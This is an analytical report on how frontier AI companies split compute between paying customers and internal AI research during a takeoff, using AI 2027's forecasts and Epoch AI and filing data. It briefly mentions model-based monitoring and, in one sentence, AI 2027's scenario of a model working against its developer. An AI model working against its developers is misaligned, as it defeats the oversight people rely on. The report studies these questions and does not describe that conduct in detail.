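# Selling AI agents or reserving compute for internal AI research during a takeoff

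## Why customers and researchers compete for the same chips

A frontier AI company trains and sells models at or near the limit of what AI can do. Its main input is compute: specialised chips, the data centres and electricity behind them, and the hours they run. In any one month, the company has a fixed stock of chips. Suppose it also has an AI agent, meaning a model that works through long tasks on its own, and the agent can program and run experiments well enough to do AI research. Customers would pay for that agent, and the company's researchers want it too, because it could help them build the next model sooner. While a chip is running the agent for a customer, it isn't running it for the researchers, so the company has to decide how many chips each side gets.

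Ordering more chips does not increase the compute a company has this month. Companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, as Axios noted in *AI's compute wars* (2026). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) writes the constraint as x + s + i = 1, so raising one share lowers at least one other. Here x is the share of compute for making models more capable, s the share for making them safer, and i the share for customers.

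### What a frontier company does with its compute

Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, as AI systems take over AI research, and its figures are forecasts. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement on chips by co-author Romeo Dean (2025), measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. Dean divides a leading company's compute into the six uses below. The last column is this report's own judgement.

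| Use | What the chips do | Could they serve customers instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Build a new model from data (pre-training), then improve it through practice on tasks (post-training) | Yes, with some loss of efficiency |
| Synthetic data generation | Run existing models to write material for training, of which the company keeps the best | Yes |
| Research experiments | Try out new designs and training methods, at small and large scale | Mostly |
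| Research automation | Run AI models that do the work of AI researchers and engineers | Yes, almost without friction |
| External deployment | Run models for customers | They already do |
| Monitoring | Run a cheaper model that checks what the other models read and write | Yes, but the other models then go unchecked |

Most of these rows are inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, rather than training, which changes the model. External deployment is inference for people outside the company, usually for payment. Internal deployment means a company running its own models in-house, above all for research. Capabilities research is everything that makes models more capable: training, experiments, data generation and the internal inference that goes with them. Safety research has no row of its own because it involves the same kinds of work for a different purpose.

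Monitoring uses some of the chips, but it hardly affects the choice between serving customers and doing internal research. Dean assumes that a model needing about a tenth as much compute checks about half of all the text going in and out. That adds about a twentieth to the compute needed for inference, whether a customer or a researcher is using it.

### Which chips can change sides

An AI company can switch chips between serving customers and helping its own researchers with almost no effort. An agent can debug a customer's payroll software and then the company's training code on the same chips, without reloading the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

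A large training run is harder to move around. Its chips all work on one model and must keep exchanging results, so they need fast links, which in practice means one well-connected cluster. Dean thought that OpenAI in 2024 had a single cluster of about 100,000 H100s and got its compute from at least three providers. He doubted that it could link chips across data centres well enough for a bigger run. Chips spread across data centres can still be used to serve customers.

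Inference speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travels from memory to processor. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the weights and a stored record of the text so far from memory. Google's eighth generation of in-house AI chips therefore comes in two versions, one with more processing power for training and one with more memory bandwidth for serving. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both "can run various workloads", though each does its own job much more efficiently. Dean's forecast includes an inference chip for 2027 with the processing power of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200. Counting in H100e leaves out bandwidth, so it would understate such a chip's value for serving customers or running AI researchers.

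How fast the company runs its models also matters. On Dean's figures, a thousand of those 2027 chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The faster setting works out to about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, so a company that wants its AI researchers to think thirty times faster gives up a lot of output it could have sold.

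Training and serving can also use the same chips at different times. Customers want immediate answers and their demand rises and falls, while much research work can wait a few hours. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios.

In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. In the same filing, it warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may turn out to suit its needs poorly. Both statements can be true because the company can move a good part of its chips from one job to another month to month, but its earlier choices limit how much it can move. Those choices, some made years before, include the type of chip, the links between chips and the length of the leases.

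### How much to sell, and which model to sell

How many chip-hours go to customers and which model they get are separate decisions, though discussions of this subject often conflate them. A company can sell a lot of compute on an old model, or a small amount on its best model at a high price and with tight usage limits.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses a new model, Agent-1, for its own research while its public product is still the older Agent-0. It releases Agent-1 only after several competitors' public models have matched or passed Agent-0. Delaying a release doesn't determine how many chips serve customers. Dean expects that in 2027 companies will delay releasing frontier models and customers will get a smaller share of compute, but that the hardware serving customers will still have grown from about 75,000 H100s in 2024 to 2 million H100 equivalents.

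The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model a company uses and the best one it sells. A company with such a gap can sell a distilled model, a smaller and cheaper model trained to imitate a larger one. The gap mostly determines what outsiders can do and what rivals can learn by training their own models on the sold model's outputs (distillation by rivals), while the split of compute between customers and research mostly determines how fast research goes. The two decisions are connected because a better model usually earns more per chip-hour.

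Regulators could act on either the split of compute or the choice of model. A compute floor is a legal minimum share of compute for a given use, such as serving customers. It constrains the split but doesn't restrict which model is on sale. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares this with other proposals, including one that would make companies do their research with a model some months old, without constraining how they split their compute.

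Even the standard definition of internal deployment confuses whether a company sells a model with how it uses its chips. The version that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adapts from earlier work covers systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Taken literally, this means that a company using half its chips to run copies of a model as AI researchers would have no internal deployment if it also sold that model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that wording. It counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or making training data, even if the public can use it too. It calls models that nobody outside the lab can use "unreleased models". The broader definition is the right one for a question about chips.

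### What changes in a takeoff

When models could only assist with research, companies used little inference internally because people can read and check only so much output. Dean's rough estimate for OpenAI in 2024 comes to about 16 minutes of model output per employee per day. Once a model can do the research itself, a company can run thousands of copies around the clock, and it then competes seriously with its own customers for inference capacity.

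A takeoff is the period in which AIs doing AI research sharply speed up AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, measures it from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan models this period using the group's estimate that it would take 18 months at full speed.

AI 2027 expresses the speed-up as an "AI R&D progress multiplier", or research progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. People misread this number easily, for a few reasons:

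- It covers algorithms only, meaning better methods for turning compute into capability. The scenario puts these at about half of current AI progress and growth in compute at the other half. On that split, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by about a quarter (a back-of-envelope sum, not a figure from the scenario).
- It includes the time that experiments take. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person does not produce a multiplier of 100 if the experiments run as slowly as before.
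- It is a relative speed. In the scenario's example, human researchers halve the cost of training a certain class of model every year. A multiplier of 100 would cut that to 3.65 days, but limits that humans would have hit after five to ten years would then arrive within 18 to 37 days.

The opportunity cost of using compute one way is the value of the best alternative use. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 to run and a customer pays $5 for it, giving the company a $3 profit. If using that hour for research would have been worth $8 to the company, selling it left the company $3 worse off. A takeoff raises the value of research. It probably also raises the price customers will pay, because an agent that can do AI research can do many other kinds of work, so the company can't tell from the takeoff alone whether to shift chips toward research or toward customers.

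AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for inference. If a company moved all its serving capacity to running AI researchers, many of them would have to wait for chips to run experiments. For this reason, Dean keeps research automation at around 6 per cent of OpenBrain's compute through 2027 and gives experiments far more. Extra thinking can make up for some of the shortage by helping researchers learn more from each result or predict it in advance. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' research judgement, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did better when it had more inference to work with. Still, most of the compute that a company takes from customers would probably go to experiments, and chips built for serving are less suited to experiments than to running AI researchers.

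### Revenue now or research now

The case for selling is that revenue buys future compute. A company with large and growing sales can order more chips, or persuade a cloud provider to build on its behalf. Dean's forecast of rapid growth in the world's chip stock depends on AI developers starting to earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Customers who are turned away may also go to a competitor and stay there. And a company that has committed to capacity in advance needs the income to pay for it. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

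The case for reserving compute for internal research is that research done now compounds. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that can join the research almost at once. New hardware takes longer, because manufacturing and construction typically take years. The paper estimates that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one developer's present compute could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands frontier companies now employ. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their most capable systems for internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI development, can give a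 company an advantage too valuable to forgo.

Whether the loop compounds depends on diminishing returns, since each advance tends to take more research effort than the last. For a world in which AI does all AI research, Chan and colleagues measure the returns to research effort with a number, r. If r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates for as long as that lasts. If r is below 1, progress fades and an early start on research is worth less. Even with a high r, the loop could be held back by shortages of experiment compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, or training runs that take months. The case for selling is weakened by the delay between earning money and getting more chips, since a data centre can easily take eighteen months to build.

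Customers also have a stake in research. In Gan's model, slowing research delays both the arrival of better AI models and the point at which research no longer needs its chips. How much the second delay hurts customers depends on whether those chips can switch to serving them. If the chips can switch immediately, customers gain a great deal when research finishes early and lose a great deal when it finishes late. If the chips can't serve customers, most of that loss disappears, and customers are waiting only for the better model.

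## How AI 2027 divides its leading company's compute

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps selling AI throughout the takeoff, but the share of its chips that serve customers falls by more than half between 2024 and late 2027. The percentages come from a supplement by Dean, who based the 2024 column on public reports about OpenAI, then guessed how a leading company's priorities would change once its models could do research. He calls these shares "a best guess not an informed forecast". He is more confident about the total number of chips, which he derived from chip production and company spending, so the first row below deserves more trust than the rest.

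| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| External deployment | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
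| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Two of the columns add up to 99 because of rounding. The last column covers only the scenario's "race" ending, in which OpenBrain continues despite signs that its newest model is working against it. Dean gives no column for the other ending, the "slowdown".

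### How many chips each use gets

Multiplying each share by the average compute for the period gives rough amounts in H100e. Dean states only a few of these amounts, such as 75,000 H100s serving customers in 2024, and he rounds slightly differently.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 | Growth from 2024 to Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External deployment | 82,500 | 1.12 million | 2.16 million | 1.95 million | 24 times |
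| Training runs | 100,000 | 1.6 million | 2.64 million | 3 million | 30 times |
| Synthetic data generation | 50,000 | 800,000 | 2.64 million | 3.3 million | 66 times |
| Research experiments | 10,000 | 240,000 | 3.36 million | 5.25 million | 525 times |
| Research automation | 2,500 | 160,000 | 720,000 | 900,000 | 360 times |
| Monitoring | 5,000 | 80,000 | 360,000 | 600,000 | 120 times |

Customers' share of OpenBrain's compute falls from 33 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent, but the total grows 60-fold, so customers end up with about 24 times as much compute. In late 2027, OpenBrain serves them with nearly eight times as much compute as Dean thinks OpenAI used for everything in 2024.

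For most of the period, OpenBrain's customers keep the compute they have but get a smaller share of each new batch. They get about 28 per cent of the compute that OpenBrain adds between 2024 and 2026, and 7.5 per cent of what it adds between 2026 and the last quarter of 2027, while experiments get 46 per cent. Customers lose compute only once, between the third and fourth quarters of 2027, when their allocation drops by about 200,000 H100e, or a tenth. A fourth-quarter share of 14.4 per cent instead of 13 would have prevented that drop, and nobody can forecast late 2027 to within 1.4 percentage points.

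Most of the extra compute for experiments doesn't come from customers. Between 2026 and the last quarter of 2027, training's share of compute falls by 20 percentage points and customers' share falls by 15, while experiments' share rises by 29. If OpenBrain had kept customers at 28 per cent and taken the difference out of experiments, customers would have had 4.2 million H100e in late 2027, and experiments would have had 3 million instead of 5.25 million. Three million is still more than 12 times what experiments had in 2026. Cutting customers' share after 2026 therefore gives OpenBrain at most 75 per cent more compute for experiments.

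AI 2027 also describes a White House contingency plan, drawn up in August 2027, to take data centres from trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent, multiplying its total by 2.5. If OpenBrain instead stopped serving customers at that point, the rest of the company would have only about 22 per cent more compute.

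### Why customers get a smaller share

Dean starts with a rough estimate of how much text OpenAI's models were processing in 2024. He assumes that 75,000 H100s were serving customers, running at about a tenth of their peak speed because live requests are hard to group efficiently. That comes to about 2 trillion tokens a day. As a check, he uses a February 2024 tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumes that this tripled by mid-2024 and then quadrupled with the release of the o1 reasoning models, and that customers send in about as much text as they get back. This also gives about 2 trillion tokens a day. The agreement is only weak evidence, since the tripling and quadrupling are guesses too.

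AI 2027 keeps the share of OpenBrain's compute that serves customers roughly level through 2025 and then lowers it, because internal work becomes more valuable and OpenBrain holds back its best models to speed up its own research. The largest drop, from 28 to 20 per cent, comes at the start of 2027, when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2.

Dean doesn't say why holding back a model would free up chips. Customers may want less of an older model, but that can't explain the second half of 2027, when the release of a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, sets off a boom in new AI products and customers' share of compute still falls from 19 to 13 per cent. The story and the table are consistent only if OpenBrain is turning customers away or serving many more of them per chip. The second is plausible because Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3.

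OpenBrain's business was mostly an online chatbot in 2024, but Dean expects it to come mainly from corporate customers paying for a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. He says OpenBrain might also sell selected institutions early access to its most sensitive capabilities, such as AI agents for cyber defence, at high prices, which would let it earn more from fewer chips. He forecasts that revenue will grow 35-fold between 2024 and 2027, somewhat faster than the compute that serves customers.

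### Why experiments grow faster than the AI workforce

Dean holds research automation at 6 per cent of compute to leave enough chips for experiments, but the supply is still tight. In the first quarter of 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 AI copies and has about 3.3 H100e of experiment compute per copy. By the fourth quarter, it runs 600,000 copies and has nearly 9 H100e per copy. Dean's 2024 figures for OpenAI (10,000 H100s for experiments and 1,000 employees) give 10 H100s per employee. So each AI researcher in late 2027 has slightly less experiment compute than an OpenAI employee had in 2024, even though it thinks tens of times faster. If OpenBrain doubled the number of copies by taking chips from experiments, each copy would have less than 4 H100e for experiments.

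The share stays at 6 per cent, but the compute behind it roughly doubles during 2027 as OpenBrain gets more chips. The average model also shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, as OpenBrain finds ways to get the same ability from a smaller network. The company can therefore run twice as many copies at nearly twice the speed, and its AI workforce writes almost four times as many tokens per second at the end of the year as at the start.

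Synthetic data generation is mostly internal inference too. Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI had GPT-4o write 500 trillion tokens and kept about one in sixteen, and that it got another 5 trillion from a larger unreleased model, reportedly called Orion. Counting data generation and research automation together, internal inference takes 21 per cent of compute in 2024, and inference for customers takes 33 per cent. The shares are 24 and 28 per cent in 2026, and 33 and 20 per cent by the first quarter of 2027. OpenBrain could switch its internal inference chips back to customers more easily than any others, and they make up a far larger share of its compute than the 6 per cent for AI researchers.

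Training's share halves because OpenBrain does no large pre-training runs in 2027. Instead, it keeps improving the big model it trained in 2026 by having it practice tasks almost continuously. In the scenario, better algorithms arrive much faster than new chips, so a giant new run would be a poor use of scarce compute. Dean also cites security, because spreading this training over more sites would mean copying the model's weights to more places where they could be stolen. He expects training compute to stay constant in absolute terms, although in his table it rises from 2.1 million to 3 million H100e during the year.

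Very little of the compute taken from customers goes to safety. Dean splits the compute OpenBrain uses for data generation, experiments and research automation between capabilities work and alignment work, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Alignment's share falls from 5 per cent in 2024 to 3 per cent in 2027, although the amount grows from about 3,000 H100e to about 280,000. At the end of the race ending, alignment gets less than 2 per cent of OpenBrain's total compute.

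### Figures that don't match

Anyone quoting these numbers should know that the scenario and its supplement disagree in several places.

In the supplement's summary, Dean puts external deployment at about 20 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2027 and experiments at 35 per cent, but no column of his table has both figures. The 20 per cent matches the first quarter, and the 35 per cent matches the fourth, when external deployment has fallen to 13 per cent. Weighted by each quarter's compute, external deployment averages about 17 per cent over the year.

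The monitoring row doesn't follow Dean's rule, which sets monitoring at a twentieth of external deployment and research automation combined. The rule gives 2 per cent for 2024, which matches the table, but about 1 per cent for the last quarter of 2027, where the table has 4 per cent. The difference is about 450,000 H100e, half as much as OpenBrain uses to run all its AI researchers.

The scenario has OpenBrain earning $35 billion in 2026, while the supplement has $45 billion. The lower figure fits better with the rest of the forecast. Dean elsewhere expects revenue to reach a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. If a company's revenue triples steadily over a year, it earns about 60 per cent of its year-end rate during that year, which would be about $30 billion here.

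The supplement also gives two figures for OpenBrain's compute spending in 2026, $30 billion in the usage table and $40 billion in the financial table. The scenario uses $40 billion. In the scenario, OpenBrain's revenue from customers falls slightly short of its compute spending that year, while in the supplement's financial table it exceeds that spending by $5 billion.

In the scenario's entry for June 2027, OpenBrain uses 25 per cent of its compute for experiments. This is roughly consistent with the table, which has 21 per cent for the second quarter and 28 per cent for the third, because the end of June falls between the two.

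The 2024 starting point for experiments is a more serious problem, and it probably makes the growth figure for experiments the least reliable of those derived from the table. Dean estimates that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for training runs as for experiments that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI, as they did at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It attributes this to the fact that companies at the frontier need a lot of compute for experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. The categories aren't the same, because Dean's training row may include trial runs that Epoch AI would count as experiments. But if half of that row was experiments, OpenAI used about 60,000 H100s for them in 2024, and the growth to late 2027 would be about 90-fold instead of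 500-fold.

Dean's forecasts of total compute have been more accurate. The forecast for around the end of 2025 was a world stock of 18 million H100e, with the leading company holding about 9 per cent, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With a world stock of around 20 million H100e, that would be 2 to 3 million.

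### How the forecast looks after 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with the first year of events. OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, and compute growth was mostly on pace, but AI had sped up AI research less than predicted. That speed-up is Dean's reason for moving compute away from customers, so by early 2026 OpenBrain's real counterparts had less reason than he expected to keep their chips for themselves.

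The group has also moved its dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. Dean's table therefore makes more sense read by capability than by calendar quarter. In it, customers get about 20 per cent of the compute when AI can do all the coding in AI research (first half of 2027), 18 per cent when it can do all the research (third quarter), and 13 per cent when it reaches superintelligence (fourth quarter).

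A smaller lead could change the compute shares. AI 2027 has OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind it. When the group graded the scenario, it put the real gap between the top US companies at 0 to 2 months. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* likewise assumes that whoever "wins the race" won't have much of a lead. A company nine months ahead can hold back its best model and still sell the best product. If it led by only a month or two, a rival would soon sell something just as good, and its customers could leave. This makes Dean's drop in external deployment less likely. But a close race also makes each month of research more valuable, and if all the leading companies held back their best models, none would lose customers by it. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

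The newer model supports Dean's view that experiments become the bottleneck, because better automated coding matters less in it as experiment compute runs short. But it leaves out the possibility that a company with an enormous supply of AI labour could move to kinds of research that need more thinking and fewer experiments. If that worked, OpenBrain would need less than 35 per cent for experiments and could run more AI researchers, or sell more. The model doesn't show which of these would be best for the company, because it assumes a fixed percentage split of research compute.

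*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their compute, and it includes a sample disclosure. In the sample, 19 per cent of compute serves customers and 64 per cent goes to capabilities research. Dean's 2025 table has 28 and about 69 per cent for 2026, counting training as capabilities research. The sample is an illustration, not a new forecast. Unlike the table, it includes idle chips, which make up 7 per cent of the total and are spares, out of service or newly installed. Seven per cent of OpenBrain's compute in late 2027 would be about a million H100e, more than all its AI researchers use.

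### Leaders with a different split

OpenBrain resembles OpenAI or Anthropic, companies that do little besides AI. A company like Google could also take chips from its other services. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google used only about 30 per cent of its AI compute to develop general-purpose AI, and most of the rest to run recommendation systems for those services. He forecasts that the share for general-purpose AI will reach 90 per cent by the end of 2027. On his figures, the compute left for Google's other work would grow only from about 1.2 million to 1.8 million H100e in three years, while the company's total grew about tenfold. If Google led the takeoff, it could move a lot of compute to research before it had to turn away paying users of its AI models.

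*How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, considers a compute floor that would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers, and a stricter version that would require 100 per cent. If the 70 per cent floor applied to OpenBrain's total compute in late 2027, customers would get at least 10.5 million H100e, more than five times what they get in Dean's table.

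## How AI companies have divided their compute since 2024

AI companies rarely publish how they split their compute, so outsiders rely on leaked financial documents, stock-market filings and researchers' estimates based on them. This evidence covers only a few companies, but it conflicts with AI 2027's forecast. The share of compute spending that went to serving customers rose at both OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and 2025, and it probably rose again at Anthropic in 2026.

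The table below uses dollar figures that Epoch AI collected or estimated. "Research" covers everything that goes into making models, including training runs, experiments and synthetic data. The last column is calculated by division. For OpenAI in 2025, the table splits the company's reported cloud bill in half because Epoch AI says only that the split was roughly even.

| Company and period | Research | Serving customers | Customers' share |
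|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

### OpenAI

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September and journalists later saw. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. The share spent on inference for customers depends on the two-year assumption. It would be 31 per cent if the $1 billion covered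 all of 2024's research, and 23 per cent if OpenAI spread the cost over three years. The documents also rely on projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI still thinks the totals are about right, because OpenAI took in around $3.7 billion that year and reportedly lost a lot of money.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of its research compute spending. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the likely size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the likely length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it started from estimates of the computation involved. The remaining 90 per cent of research spending paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI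 never released. So if OpenAI had wanted to move chips from research to customers, most of its research chips would have been doing work that is easier to interrupt than a giant training run.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion. If that bill was split evenly, OpenAI's spending on inference grew about four and a half times in a year, while its spending on research grew by about 60 per cent.

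### Anthropic

Epoch AI's split of Anthropic's 2025 compute is based on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models, and Epoch AI counts all of that as research. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and expected gross margin of 40 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. It treats the other 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as inference compute.

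That estimate may be slightly too high. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, and they kept $360 million of the proceeds in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If Anthropic counts that money as a direct cost, inference cost closer to $2.3 billion and the customers' share was 36 per cent.

The share spent on serving customers was almost certainly lower in 2024. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was about $2.5 billion, and its revenue was $386 million, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Even if serving customers had cost Anthropic twice its revenue, that would have been no more than 31 per cent of the bill.

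For 2026, the best source is Anthropic's S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic published it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. In it, the company writes that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The accounts combine training and deployment in one line, compute and infrastructure. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, notes that this line covers more than serving customers.

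Anthropic reports its revenue per dollar of compute, which it calls "compute efficiency". Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the ratio for the end of 2025, and Sacra gives most of the rest. The compute figures for the first two quarters in the table and the ratio for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the other figures.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
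|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

These totals limit what the split could have been. If serving customers still cost Anthropic 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did in 2025, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the company's entire compute bill, so the cost per dollar must have fallen. At 40 cents, customers would account for 69 per cent of compute spending, and at 20 cents, 34 per cent. Their share stayed at 40 per cent only if the cost fell to about 23 cents, a gross margin of 77 per cent. That would mean Anthropic's margin almost doubled in under a year, so it seems more likely that the customers' share rose.

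In the filing, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for 2025 come to about $7.3 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's split. If the whole difference was spent on research, the share spent on serving customers would drop from 40 to 37 per cent.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending is still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic's third-quarter spending was almost $40 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic has also committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, mostly for chips and data centres. Tully calculates that 70 per cent of the value of the main infrastructure contracts in the original filing is "non-cancellable". If Anthropic has fewer customers than it expects, it will still have to pay for much of this capacity, and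 its researchers would be the obvious people to use it.

### Two smaller developers

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Both spent far more on research than on serving customers, but they had few customers to serve, so this doesn't show that they were holding chips back. MiniMax took in $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai $27 million in the first half. Z.ai also releases models that anyone can download, so some of its users run them on chips that its accounts don't include.

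Denain and Wu used the same documents to estimate what the two companies spent on final training runs. They matched each company's research spending to the models it released a quarter later, estimated the computation used to train those models and converted it to dollars. Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 per cent.

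Companies behind the frontier can copy what worked for the leaders, so final training runs should take a larger share of their research budgets than of the leaders'. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because their data covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

Epoch AI gives MiniMax's research compute as $142 million for three quarters in one place and $141 million for four quarters in another, although the longer period includes the shorter one. One of the periods is presumably mislabelled, but the difference is too small to matter here.

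### Why dollars are a rough guide to chips

A dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of compute. Anthropic spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet ended the year with roughly three-quarters as much data-centre power, according to an OpenAI memo to investors. Epoch AI's central estimates of their chip stocks are 1.19 million H100 equivalents for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for compute because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips. OpenAI may also have overestimated its competitor's capacity.

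Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices than it usually pays. If most of that compute served customers, then serving customers took up a smaller share of Anthropic's chips than of its compute spending.

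Chips that cost the same can also do very different amounts of work. Research chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job, as Denain and Wu note, but companies keep the chips in a final training run busy. Counting in H100e also understates how much better newer chips are at inference. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

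"Inference" in these accounts generally means inference for customers. A model practising on tasks during training spends much of its time generating answers, but the company counts that as research. It also counts synthetic data as research, and probably the agents that its own researchers use. This makes research automation, the use of compute that AI 2027 is most concerned with, almost invisible in the public figures. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. If such use began at 1 per cent of a company's compute and doubled every month, it would reach 64 per cent in six months if total compute stayed the same. So either these agents started from a tiny share or their growth will soon slow.

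Free users count as customers too. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and those who pay nothing use chips just as subscribers do. Companies may record the cost of free users under sales or marketing, so their accounts can differ in what they count as spending on serving customers. A company can cut free use to make more compute available for research without immediately losing much revenue.

The largest omission is probably the compute Microsoft has used to run OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own products. OpenAI's accounts before 2026 included a fifth of the resulting revenue and none of the compute. Epoch AI's high estimate is that including it would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total compute. Counting all of it as customer use would raise the customers' share from 26 to 41 per cent in 2024 and from about 50 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The increase between the two years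 is similar either way. OpenAI doesn't control those chips and probably couldn't move them to research. Anthropic is in the same position with the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their customers, though its accounts do include that compute, which was roughly a tenth of its total in 2025.

### Who gets the chips when there are too few

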